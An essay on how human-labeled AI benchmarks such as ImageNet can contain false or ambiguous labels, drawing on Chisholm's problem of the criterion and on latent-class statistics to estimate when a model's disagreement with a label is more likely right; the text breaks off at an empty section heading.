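# Human-labeled benchmarks as a test of AI reliability, and when an AI answer should override the label

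## Judging a source by cases already known

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or inputs, with recorded answers, that researchers use to score artificial intelligence (AI) models. Each question or input and its recorded answer form an item. The recorded answer is the item's label, also called the gold label or answer key. For many benchmarks, crowd workers or subject specialists supply the labels. A model that gives the recorded answer on most items scores high, and its makers and users take the score as a sign of how far they can trust it on similar work.

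A label error is a label that is false, or that belongs to a question with no single correct answer as stated. AI models have exposed some of these errors by giving different answers. Accepting the model's answer in place of the label is called overriding the label. It is hard to judge whether this is reasonable, because the reason for trusting the model was that it agreed with the labels.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) illustrates this with ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs. A model gets five guesses per picture and is marked right if one of them matches the label. In the example, a photograph of a dog sitting on a street is labeled "miniature schnauzer". The model guesses "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "mailbox", "street sign" and "Irish terrier", and is marked wrong, although every guess is plausible for that picture.

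The label and the model disagree about the dog's breed, and the photograph may not settle which is right, because the schnauzer breeds differ mainly in size and a photograph can be a poor guide to size. People looked at the picture and agreed on the label, which is evidence for it. The model may have been right about thousands of other pictures, but "right" there means only that it gave the same answers as people did.

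### How a benchmark produces a score

Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a predictive benchmark as having four parts: a problem that defines what the model must predict, data split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public ranking. MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s, is a simple example. Each item is a small grayscale image of a handwritten digit, labeled with a number from 0 to 9, and the best current methods match the label on about 99.87% of the evaluation images.

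The score itself is an average. Write f for the model, xᵢ for the input of item i, yᵢ for its label, and n for the number of items. The metric ℓ assigns an error to each item; in the simplest case the error is 0 if the model's answer matches the label and 1 if it doesn't. The error rate on the benchmark is then

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

and accuracy is 1 minus that rate. A model that matches the label on 920 of 1,000 items has an error rate of 0.08 and an accuracy of 92%. The formula has a term for the label and no term for the truth. Where a label is false, a model that gives the true answer collects an error.

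Benchmarks gained their standing because a funder needed a way to measure progress in AI. In 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a substantial part of a visual system, and promises on that scale were common. The main funder, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, later had to work out whether anyone had made progress. In the late 1980s it settled on what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined concrete problems, public data for building the systems, and scoring on data that the builders had not seen. The agency could now compare systems without relying on the researchers' own claims, though it still had to trust whoever supplied the correct answers.

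### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether anyone can judge a source in this way. The oldest full statement of the argument comes from Sextus Empiricus, a Greek physician and philosopher who probably lived in the second or third century AD. He was a Pyrrhonian skeptic, so he suspended judgment on disputed questions, including whether knowledge is possible. His opponents, the Stoics and the Epicureans, both held that there is a criterion of truth, a standard for finding out what is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* explains that the Epicureans counted sense perceptions as truths that need no proof, while the Stoics relied on a special kind of impression whose nature guarantees that it is true.

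Sextus starts from a conflict between observers, since animals and humans perceive the same thing differently, and so do two people. Humans cannot settle the conflict by consulting human perception, because they are a party to it and are "rather in need of a judge than competent to pass judgement", in the translation that Sankey uses in *Epistemic relativism and the problem of the criterion* (2011). A judge would need a criterion, and someone would have to prove that the criterion is sound. But telling a good proof from a bad one also takes a criterion, so the reasoning is circular. One can escape the circle by adopting the criterion without proof, but then it has no justification. One can also support it with a further criterion, but that one will need support in turn, and so on without end.

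Sextus adds that someone who has never met Socrates cannot tell whether a picture of him is a good likeness. He argues that the intellect is in the same position with the senses, since it has only their reports and never the objects themselves. So is the program that scores the schnauzer photograph, since it can compare two descriptions of the dog but has no access to the dog itself.

The problem resurfaced with Montaigne in the late 1500s and several times after that. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion*, philosophers discuss it today mainly because of the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. He published a lecture on it in 1973, and the reprinted text, *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982), explains it with a pile of apples. We can easily sort good apples from bad ones because we already know how each kind looks and tastes. Sorting beliefs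 is harder because we are still looking for a way to tell good ones from bad ones. There are also good and bad ways of sorting beliefs, and we would have to sort those first.

He reduces the problem to two questions:

- (A) What do we know, and how far does our knowledge extend?
- (B) How do we decide, in a particular case, whether we know?

A and B each seem to require an answer to the other first. To answer B, we could study the known cases and work out what distinguishes them, but we need an answer to A to know which cases those are. To answer A, we could apply a standard to each case, but that standard is the answer to B.

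Chisholm sees three ways to respond. The skeptic concludes that nobody can answer either question. The methodist starts with an answer to B, a general standard, and uses it to decide what we know. Chisholm's examples are John Locke and David Hume, who held that a belief is credible only if it stands in the right relation to sense experience. The particularist starts with an answer to A, particular things we know, and derives the standards from them. Chisholm's examples are Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish critic of Hume, and G. E. Moore, whom he imagines raising a hand and saying he knows very well that it is a hand. If a philosophical theory implies that nobody can know this, the particularist takes that as a reason to reject the theory.

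Chisholm sides with Reid and Moore. He complains that the methodist's standard is both sweeping and arbitrary, since Locke never explained how he arrived at his. Hume's version also rejects real knowledge along with error, for it leaves people knowing about their present sensations and hardly anything else, not even trees, houses or other people. Reid used the example of a traveler to show how a particular case can discredit a general direction. The traveler may follow a wrong road for a long time without suspecting it, but when the road ends in a coal pit, it takes no great judgment to see that he has gone wrong.

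Chisholm also denies that knowing something requires first applying a test to it. From the many cases in which people plainly see or remember correctly, he derives a cautious rule, which he credits to Augustine, that it is more reasonable to trust the senses than to distrust them. Under this rule, it is reasonable to trust them until something about the particular occasion, such as a memory of having taken a drug, gives a positive reason not to. He would derive all his rules this way, by fitting them to the clear cases, as Aristotle did with the rules of the syllogism.

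The standard objection to all three responses is that each assumes what its rivals deny. The methodist assumes a criterion. The skeptic assumes that neither question can be answered independently of the other, and that without an independent answer there can be no answer at all. The particularist assumes a stock of known truths, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that her problem is more than a failure to persuade opponents. Her starting cases have no support if she gives no reasons for them, and if she does give reasons, she is no longer starting from those cases. Chisholm concedes that "we can deal with the problem only by begging the question." His positive case for particularism is simply that we do know many things.

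The philosopher Robert Amico objected that this restates the assumption without giving an independent reason to reject the other two views. Chisholm replied that the problem has no solution, and that particularism is the best of the bad options because it at least lets us reach a reasonable account of knowledge. Refusing to start as Chisholm does also creates a problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, a rule that no source yields knowledge until we know it to be reliable leads back to the problem of the criterion.

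I suspect few people who build benchmarks lose sleep over the Pyrrhonists, and they don't need to.

Chisholm's position depends on the quality of its starting cases, which are so plain that doubting them is stranger than doubting any theory that conflicts with them.

### The benchmark inference

Set out in steps, the reasoning from a benchmark score to trust in a model runs as follows:

1. These labels are correct.
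2. The model agrees with most of them.
3. The items represent some wider class of questions.
4. So the model is reliable on that class.

Testing a model on a human-labeled benchmark is particularism applied to a machine. The benchmark's builder first settles the correct answers to a few thousand items, without consulting the model, and then uses them to decide whether the model is a good source. A methodist would instead start from a general rule, for example that a model deserves trust if it has trained on enough data, and would accept any answer from a model that satisfies it. Chisholm's objection applies here, because the methodist has to explain why we should accept that rule. Anyone defending it would probably point to how such models score on benchmarks.

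Premise 2 is a matter of counting, though what gets counted can be weak evidence of reliability. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that under ImageNet's five-guess rule, a model that answers "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a picture of a miniature schnauzer earns full marks.

The statistical core of Premise 3 is an inference from a model's error on the benchmark to its error on new items. Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together suffice for this inference. First, the evaluation items must be independent of the model, which rules out contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in the training data. Second, the items must be independent samples from a single distribution. Third, there must be enough of them. Under these conditions, the law of large numbers ensures that the measured error is close to the expected error,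 which is the average over the whole distribution.

Even careful sampling doesn't guarantee that models will score as well on new items. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new evaluation set for ImageNet, imitating the way the original pictures were collected. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which model is better more firmly than claims about how often a model will be right. A claim about image classification in general needs more support, including evidence from other benchmarks and an argument that the items and the metric capture the task.

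None of the three statistical conditions requires the labels to be true. The expected error is the rate at which the model would disagree with the *labels* if the same process kept producing them indefinitely. If the people who made the labels consistently confuse two breeds, a model that has learned their confusion will score well, and the statistical estimate of its future score will be accurate. Premise 3 therefore supports only the conclusion that the model will keep agreeing with the labels on new items. Premise 1 is needed to conclude that its answers will be right.

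That premise fails often enough to matter. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues revised items from fifteen popular benchmarks to remove label errors and ambiguity. On the cleaned items, the leading language models of the time still failed at some elementary-school word problems, and the faulty labels had helped to hide these failures. Once people know that an answer key has mistakes, they take a model's last few misses for mistakes in the key.

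### Labels come out of a procedure

Moore knows that he has a hand without relying on instructions or a vote. Chisholm accepts a demand from Cardinal Mercier, an earlier writer on the problem, that the ultimate test of truth not be an external authority, since any doubts one has can extend to the authority. Chisholm says that his own approach meets this demand because he has not appealed to "science" or to the scientists of his culture. Someone who uses a benchmark does appeal to an external authority, usually without having looked at most of the items.

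The user relies on a procedure. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, in *Position* (2026), describe how people make "ground truth", the labels that researchers treat as true. For ImageNet, the organizers hired about 49,000 workers from 167 countries through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. At least ten workers checked whether each picture contained a given thing, and the organizers kept the pictures on which enough workers agreed. The label "miniature schnauzer" therefore means that enough workers said yes when asked whether the picture contained a miniature schnauzer. The same workers might also have said yes if asked about a standard schnauzer.

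Even when labels come from experts, they depend on the rules used to assign them. A widely used benchmark from 1981 describes mushrooms by their physical features and labels each one edible or poisonous, following the Audubon Society's field guide to North American mushrooms. The guide listed the edibility of some mushrooms as unknown, and the benchmark labels these poisonous. That rule is sensible for deciding what to eat but bad for testing a model, especially because no record survives of which mushrooms were unknown. If a model calls one of them edible, its answer is scored as an error, though nobody can tell from the data whether the model was wrong.

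Labels based on instrument data still depend on human choices. One catalog of Martian impact craters counted a crater as fresh only if the archive held a picture of the same spot from before the impact. It probably labeled some fresh craters "not fresh" because no spacecraft had photographed the place in time. In another Mars project, a model that sorted the surface into 14 types of terrain reached 74% accuracy. The researchers merged the types into 5, trained a new model on the coarser labels, and got 92%. Högberg and colleagues argue that which set of labels is right depends on the use. People choosing a landing site for a rover, for example, would have to decide which distinctions they need.

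From such cases they conclude that every ground truth is a human construction and that none is simply the objective truth. The cases support the first claim better than the second. Somebody chose to record mushrooms as edible or poisonous, but that choice does not affect whether a mushroom poisons people. Nor do such choices make all labels equally doubtful. A reader who looks at a clearly written 7 in MNIST knows that it is a 7, much as Moore knows that he has a hand, whatever the annotators were paid. The reader can be less sure of a dog's breed from a photograph, and less sure still of the edibility of a mushroom that no expert could vouch for. The argument is strongest when the user of a label cannot check it by looking.

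For those labels, question B comes back. Why trust the procedure? The available answers are that the workers agreed, or that the experts had the right training, or that the field guide is a respected one. Each is a general standard that people accept first and then use to turn out particular labels, which is what Chisholm called methodism. **A benchmark is particularist toward the model, but it rests on a method for its labels.**

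A builder can test the labeling method, for instance by adding pictures with known answers to the workers' queue. But somebody had to label those pictures too, which starts Sextus's regress. In practice the regress stops when someone the builder trusts looks at a picture and sees what is in it, which is something like one of Chisholm's plain cases. The published label, though, may also depend on thousands of other people, a set of instructions and a rule for counting votes.

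If premise 1 is beyond question, the model's answer about the schnauzer can only be a mistake, and no benchmark could show that a model is more accurate than the people who wrote the labels. Högberg and colleagues mention the same difficulty for anyone who hopes to build a system that surpasses human ability and then scores it against human answers. Chisholm's rule for the senses suggests a milder policy of accepting a label until there is evidence against it for that particular item. For the schnauzer, that evidence could come from the dog's pedigree papers or a breeder who knew it.

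If a model has matched nearly all the other labels, its disagreement with one label might also be evidence that the label is wrong, even though our trust in the model is based on those other labels. The strength of that evidence depends on how often labels of that kind are wrong, how often the model is wrong, and whether both tend to be wrong on the same pictures.

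## What a score means when some labels are wrong

A benchmark of yes-or-no questions makes it easiest to calculate how strongly a model's disagreement counts against a label. Let a be the model's accuracy, the share of items on which it gives the *true* answer, and let e be the label error rate, the share of labels that are false. Assume for now that model errors and label errors are independent, so the model is equally likely to be wrong whether an item's label is true or false.

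The model can match a label in two ways. Both may be right, which happens with probability a(1−e), or both may be wrong, which happens with probability (1−a)e. With only two options, two wrong answers are the same answer, so the model earns the point. The expected score is therefore

score = a(1−e) + (1−a)e

A perfect model's score equals the share of labels that are right. If 5% of the labels are false, it scores 95%, and another model can score higher only by repeating some of the false labels. *TamilEOT* (2026), which describes a dataset for detecting when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a turn, applies this reasoning to its own labels. It estimates that 97.1% of them are right, so a measured accuracy much above that would mean agreeing with the labelers' errors.

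The formula simplifies to e + (1−2e)a, so each point of true accuracy adds 1−2e points to the score, or 0.9 points when e is 5%. Independent label errors therefore shrink the gaps between models' scores but don't change their ranking.

Anyone who knows e can calculate accuracy from the score as a = (score − e)/(1−2e). A score of 86% with 5% false labels gives an accuracy of 90%. The correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who are ill, and gave a formula to correct it. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply a more general version to AI models that grade other models, with separate rates for accepting right and wrong answers. The correction becomes less reliable as labels get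 worse. At e = 40% the divisor is only 0.2, so one point of sampling error in the score becomes five points in the estimated accuracy.

### When the model and the label disagree

On a yes-or-no item, a disagreement means that exactly one of the two is right. The model is right and the label wrong with probability ae, and the reverse has probability (1−a)(1−e). Given a disagreement, the chance that the model is right is

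ae / (ae + (1−a)(1−e))

This exceeds one half when ae > (1−a)(1−e). Expanding the right-hand side to 1 − a − e + ae and canceling ae gives a > 1−e. So when the model and the label disagree, the model is more likely to be right exactly when its accuracy, a, is higher than the labels' accuracy, 1−e.

The table works this out for 1,000 items, 50 of which have false labels.

| | Model with 90% accuracy | Model with 98% accuracy |
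|---|---|---|
| Both right | 855 | 931 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 1 |
| Only the model right | 45 | 49 |
| Only the label right | 95 | 19 |
| Score | 86% | 93.2% |
| Chance the model is right in a disagreement | 32% | 72% |

Even a model that is right nine times in ten is wrong in about two thirds of its disagreements with this key. Overriding the key whenever the two differ would correct 45 false labels but replace 95 true ones. With the stronger model, the same policy would correct 49 false labels and replace 19 true ones.

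An accuracy of 90% isn't enough because that model is right 9 times for every error, while the labels are right 19 times. The other model is right 49 times for every error, which makes it more reliable than the labels, but not by enough to skip checking.

All this assumes that we know both a and e, and a single score can't supply them. Each of these combinations produces a score of 86%:

| Model accuracy | False labels | Chance the model is right in a disagreement |
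|---|---|---|
| 86% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 5% | 32% |
| 95% | 10% | 68% |
| 100% | 14% | 100% |

In one of the middle two rows, the model is right 90% of the time and the labels 95%, and in the other the figures are swapped. Both rows give a score of 86%, because the score measures only how often the two sources agree. The people running the benchmark decided beforehand which source to treat as the answer key. Adding items to the benchmark would make the 86% more precise but would not show which row is true.

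Hui and Walter (1980) mention in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that computer diagnosis looks less accurate than it really is if researchers score it against a physician's diagnosis and assume the physician is correct.

### Estimating error rates without a trusted key

More raters can supply the missing information. Suppose a second model, B, answers the same yes-or-no items as model A. The true accuracies of the labels, A and B are 95%, 90% and 98%, but we can observe only how often each pair agrees. If all errors are independent, the labels agree with A on 86% of items and with B on 93.2%, and A agrees with B on 88.4%.

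Define a source's margin as twice its accuracy minus 1, which is 0 for coin-flipping and 1 for perfection. Under independence, twice the agreement rate of two sources minus 1 equals the product of their margins. The three observed rates then give 0.72 for labels and A, 0.864 for labels and B, and 0.768 for A and B. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third cancels the models' margins and leaves the square of the labels' margin:

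0.72 × 0.864 / 0.768 = 0.81

The labels' margin is therefore 0.9 and their accuracy 95%, which we can calculate without looking up any answers. The calculation must assume that the sources are right more than half the time, because three sources that were nearly always wrong would agree with one another just as often.

Statisticians call methods of this kind latent-class models because they treat each item's true answer as a hidden class. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, built one for medical records, in which a patient's true response to a question may be unavailable. Their method handles questions with several possible answers. It starts with a rough guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates, for each possible true answer, how often each rater gives each response. It then uses those rates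 to recompute the probability of each possible true answer, giving more weight to raters who look more reliable. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

The data can determine the raters' error rates and the share of items whose true answer is yes only if we observe at least as many free frequencies as there are unknowns. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) counts both for raters who may miss a true yes at one rate and a true no at another. Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes and no, and because the frequencies of these patterns must add up to 1, seven are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns: the share of true yeses and two error rates for each rater. That leaves no spare frequencies to test the model, so the data can match it perfectly even if its assumptions are false. Four raters give fifteen free frequencies and nine unknowns,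 and the six extra frequencies can test whether the model fits. Two raters give only three free frequencies for five unknowns, and a benchmark with one set of labels and one AI model has only two raters.

Hui and Walter found a way to estimate error rates with only two raters, in their case diagnostic tests, by using two populations. Two tests give three free frequencies in each population, six altogether. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, there are also six unknowns: two error rates per test and the share of sick people in each population. The shares must differ for the second population to add information.

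Their example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, in a school district in the southern United States and in a Missouri sanatorium. From the test results alone, they estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had the disease, and that Mantoux missed 3.4% of true cases and Tine 3.1%. These estimates of missed cases were close to the rates among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, where Mantoux missed 3.0% and Tine 3.3%. The culture results did not check the estimates of false alarms.

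Hui and Walter also assume that the two tests err independently among patients with the same true state. They call this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But their own two tests both look for a hardened swelling on the arm after 48 hours, so they hardly meet this assumption. A benchmark has the same problem when its raters are people and models that learned from what people wrote.

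### When raters make the same mistakes

Suppose the labels in the earlier example are instead 95% accurate and both models are 90% accurate. The models' errors are independent of the labels' errors but not of each other. If the two models' errors were also independent of each other, both models would be wrong on 1% of items, and they would agree with each other on 82%. Here both are wrong on 5%, perhaps because they trained on the same misleading pages. Each model still agrees with the labels on 86% of items, but the models now agree with each other on 90%.

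The three-source calculation then puts the labels at about 90% accuracy and each model at about 95%, nearly the reverse of the true figures, because it counts the models' shared errors as evidence against the labels. A user who trusted these estimates would think a model had a 66% chance of being right when it disagreed with a label, but the true chance is still 32%.

Torrance found the same pattern in computer simulations of diagnosis. Raters who shared errors looked more accurate than they were, and an independent rater in the group looked less accurate. Torrance‐Rynard, in *Effects of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic test performance*, reports fairly small bias in many settings and worse bias when a disease is rare and the tests raise many false alarms. *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) likewise found generally small bias,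 even when a moderately strong hidden factor affected both tests. But small errors matter more when deciding whether to override a label, because that decision depends on whether the model or the labels are more accurate, and the two may be only a few points apart. In the example above, errors of about five points reversed the order.

The models in that example have an error correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always go wrong together. Researchers have measured higher correlations between leading models' errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two responses was better. Three judges from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, matched 91% to 93% of the reference labels on one dataset, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times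 as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

More accurate models also seem to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option exam questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. The rate was higher for pairs of more accurate models, even when the models came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

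Adding more models therefore helps less than it seems to. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators. A standard formula puts the number of independent votes at k/(1+(k−1)ρ), where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. The panel's majority matched the human majority on 72% of items, where independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they matched the human majority only 90.9% of the time. Dawid and Skene's method and other weighting schemes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

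*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models scored 84.3% on a benchmark of Colombian law, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

All of these studies treat the labels as true, which can inflate the correlations. Where a label is false, two models that both give the true answer are counted as making the same mistake. For example, if two judges each have a true accuracy of 96.7%, their errors are independent, and 5% of the reference labels are false, then each judge scores 92%. Their apparent error correlation is 0.56, and they are marked wrong together about 7.5 times as often as independence predicts. Hossain and colleagues report almost exactly these figures for the three leading judges.

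That doesn't show that 5% of their labels are false. They tested the effect of bad labels by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the average correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran that test on ten weaker judges, which were right only about 63% of the time. Those judges make so many errors that a few false labels hardly change the correlation. For judges that are right more than 90% of the time, false labels could account for much of what looks like shared error.

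Contradictions give better evidence of shared error, and they need no labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave models pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the same falsehood. In a test of 15 openly available models, up to 37% of the claims that two models' written answers jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone could establish that at least 11% were. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because without labels these look like correct answers. Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation but made little difference to how often both accepted a falsehood.

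A latent-class model can account for shared errors, but doing so adds unknowns. *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests* explains that standard methods then need at least four tests, and that with fewer the results depend heavily on the researcher's prior assumptions about the tests. *CARE* (2026) applies this approach to AI judges by modeling hidden influences on all of them, such as a shared weakness for long answers. However, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that when judges give numerical scores, researchers cannot detect an error common to every judge from the scores and their disagreements without an external anchor or further assumptions. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples as the anchor, which means that the statistician, like Chisholm, needs some particular cases that are already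 known.

### When the model repeats the errors in the key

The score formula also changes if the model shares errors with the labels. If c is the share of items on which both are wrong, the score on yes-or-no items becomes a − e + 2c, and the chance that the model is right when it disagrees with the label becomes (e − c)/(1 − a + e − 2c).

Gorbett and colleagues calculate how often two sources with error rates of 10% and 5% could both be wrong. Both are wrong on 0.5% of items if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the first source repeats all of the second's errors. In the first table, the weaker model has the 10% error rate and the labels have the 5% rate. That model's true accuracy is 90%, but it could score anywhere from 86% to 95%, depending on how many of the false labels it repeats. If it scores 95%, the model is wrong every time it disagrees with a label.

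Shared errors don't change the threshold for an override. When the model and the label make the same mistake, they agree, so in a disagreement the model is still more likely to be right exactly when it is more accurate than the labels. For a model with 98% accuracy, sharing errors raises the chance that it is right in a disagreement from 72% to 100% if it is wrong only where the label is wrong too. But shared errors also leave fewer false labels among the disagreements, and rechecking only the disagreements will never find the rest.

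In medicine, *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test* notes that errors a test shares with an imperfect reference standard raise the agreement between them, but don't necessarily lead researchers to overestimate the test's accuracy. By the formula for yes-or-no items, a model's score exceeds its true accuracy when the model repeats more than half of the false labels (c > e/2). Consistent with this, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) proved in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* that, for any number of options, a model's score is a lower bound on its accuracy if the model gives the true answer more often than any particular wrong one on the items where the label is false.

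If annotators tend to be right on the same items, the rate at which they agree gives an upper bound on their average accuracy. For example, if they agree 81% of the time, their average accuracy is at most about the square root of that, 90%. A model that scores above this bound against the combined labels is more accurate than the average annotator. That isn't enough to justify an override, because the model would be replacing the majority's answer, and a majority of several annotators can be much more accurate than any one of them.

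How often models repeat human label errors is harder to say. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) gives indirect evidence from a method that estimates how many labels in a set of pictures are wrong without using any labels known to be correct. When about 20% of the labels in a ten-category set were randomly scrambled, the method estimated 19%. In a hundred-category set labeled by people, 41% of the labels were wrong, but the method estimated about 19% with one model and less than 14% with another. One possible explanation is that people's errors, unlike random ones, tend to involve easily confused categories, and that the models confuse the same categories.

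A less accurate model can outrank a more accurate one if it shares more of the key's errors. Suppose 5% of the labels are false. A model that is 96% accurate and repeats three fifths of the false labels scores 97%, while a model that is 98% accurate and makes independent errors scores 93.2%. Kim and colleagues produced a similar distortion by using one model's answers as the key for the others. Scores came out too high for less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the model that supplied the key, and too low for more accurate ones. Fiedler (2026) warns in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that correcting for an LLM judge's errors can also produce a wrong ranking. If researchers measure the judge's error rates once and use them for two different models, the comparison can favor the wrong model with high apparent confidence.

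### Many options and single items

With more than two options, the model and the label can both be wrong and still disagree. If the model is right with probability a and the label is independently wrong with probability e, the expected score is a(1−e) + (1−a)e·m, where m is the chance that two wrong answers match. For yes-or-no items, m is 1. For four options, it is one third if each wrong answer is a random pick. It is close to 0 when the answer is something like a large number that the model has to work out.

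On a hard benchmark of that last kind, a model might be right 75% of the time and the answer key 70%. When they disagree, the model is right 47% of the time, the key 37%, and neither 16%. The model is more likely to be right than the key, but its answer is still more likely wrong than right. Replacing the label with the model's answer would improve the benchmark slightly on average, but someone who needed the correct answer would do better to work the problem again.

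The formulas also use averages, while an override concerns one item. *TamilEOT* records whether two sources of evidence agreed on each label. An estimated 99.3% of the labels were right where the sources agreed, and 93.5% where they disagreed. Suppose a model disagrees with one of these labels, and that the model is 95% accurate on both kinds and errs independently of the labels. Using the overall label error rate of 2.9%, the model has a 36% chance of being right. The chance is 12% if the sources agreed on the label and 57% if they disagreed. So if we used only the average, we would keep the label in every case, but with the separate rates we would choose the model's answer where the sources disagreed. In practice the model is probably less accurate on those items too, which would lower the 57%.

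When builders keep only the questions that models fail, they also favor questions with false labels. An estimated error rate also depends on who checked the labels. The figures for the Tamil labels come from 197 clips that one person judged after a single listen. On three of those clips, all seven of the project's labelers disagreed with that person in the same direction, and replaying the clips showed that the labelers were right.

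## ImageNet: photographs relabeled again and again

The ImageNet labels in general use date from 2012. The organizers of an annual contest chose 1,000 classes and collected over a million training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. They never published the test labels, so researchers score their models on the validation set. Since 2020 several teams have relabeled all or part of that set, and their labels differ from one another and from the originals.

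### From search query to label

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the pictures got their labels. For each class, the organizers queried several search engines with the synonyms, sometimes adding the name of the parent class ("whippet dog"), and repeated the search in other languages. Each picture was labeled with the class whose search had returned it. Crowd workers then checked the pictures, seeing a definition of that one class and not knowing what the other 999 were.

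The workers could reject a picture but not relabel it. If a search for one terrier breed returned a picture of another, a worker who couldn't tell ImageNet's 24 terrier breeds apart would accept it. A picture of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse would pass the check for any of the four objects, so its label depended on which search had found it.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the organizers checked the labels and found 5 annotation errors, for a precision of 99.7%. But precision here means the share of pictures that contain the labeled object, so the desk picture counts as right under any of its four possible labels.

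Duplicate pictures give the clearest evidence that a label can record the search query used to find a picture. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found 29 pairs of pixel-identical validation pictures in which the two copies have different labels. A model that gives the same answer for identical pictures will be marked wrong on at least one picture in each pair.

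Models have also learned biases from the search used to collect the pictures. Tsipras and colleagues had annotators choose among candidate labels for 10,000 validation pictures. Of these, 2,156 showed objects from more than one class, and in 650 of those most annotators picked a main object other than the labeled one. Models still gave the original label for such pictures much more often than they would by choosing randomly among the objects. In pictures labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, the annotators saw mainly a military uniform. A model can do well on this class by learning that uniforms often appear in pictures with that label, which raises its score without making it better at recognizing what a picture shows.

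### False, incomplete and ill-defined labels

An ImageNet label can be false or incomplete. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, show a photograph labeled "pier" in which they found a suspension bridge and a cliff but no pier. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, show another photograph labeled "pier" that does contain a pier, along with a speedboat, a sandbar and a seashore, which are also ImageNet classes. A model that answers "speedboat" for the second photograph is marked wrong even though its answer is correct.

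A false label can be hard to detect. Volkov and colleagues changed "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder" on a picture of a snake. The two species evolved to look alike, and non-experts can hardly tell them apart. Using a reverse image search, the annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Of the two species, only sidewinders live in North American deserts. The deciding evidence was therefore the picture's origin, which neither a model nor a crowd worker could get from the picture alone.

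Other labels can't be judged true or false until someone decides what the class means. WordNet defines "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with sunlight, but the pictures in that class show sunglasses, which have their own class. The class "tiger cat" contains striped domestic cats, South American wild cats and many tigers. If the label is "sunglass" and the model answers "sunglasses", both can be right about the picture, as can two people who disagree about what a word means. More evidence about the picture won't settle these cases, so someone has to redefine the class or merge it with another.

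Redefining a class can change the error rate without changing any labels. Kisel and colleagues had an expert check the 200 validation pictures in four classes of the weasel family. The label was right for 44% of the pictures labeled "weasel", 68% of those labeled "mink", 32% of those labeled "polecat" and 2% of those labeled "black-footed ferret", a total of 73 pictures. Of the "black-footed ferret" pictures, 80% showed domestic ferrets. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) renamed the class to match, which makes 112 of the 200 labels right.

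### Corrections from 2020 to 2022

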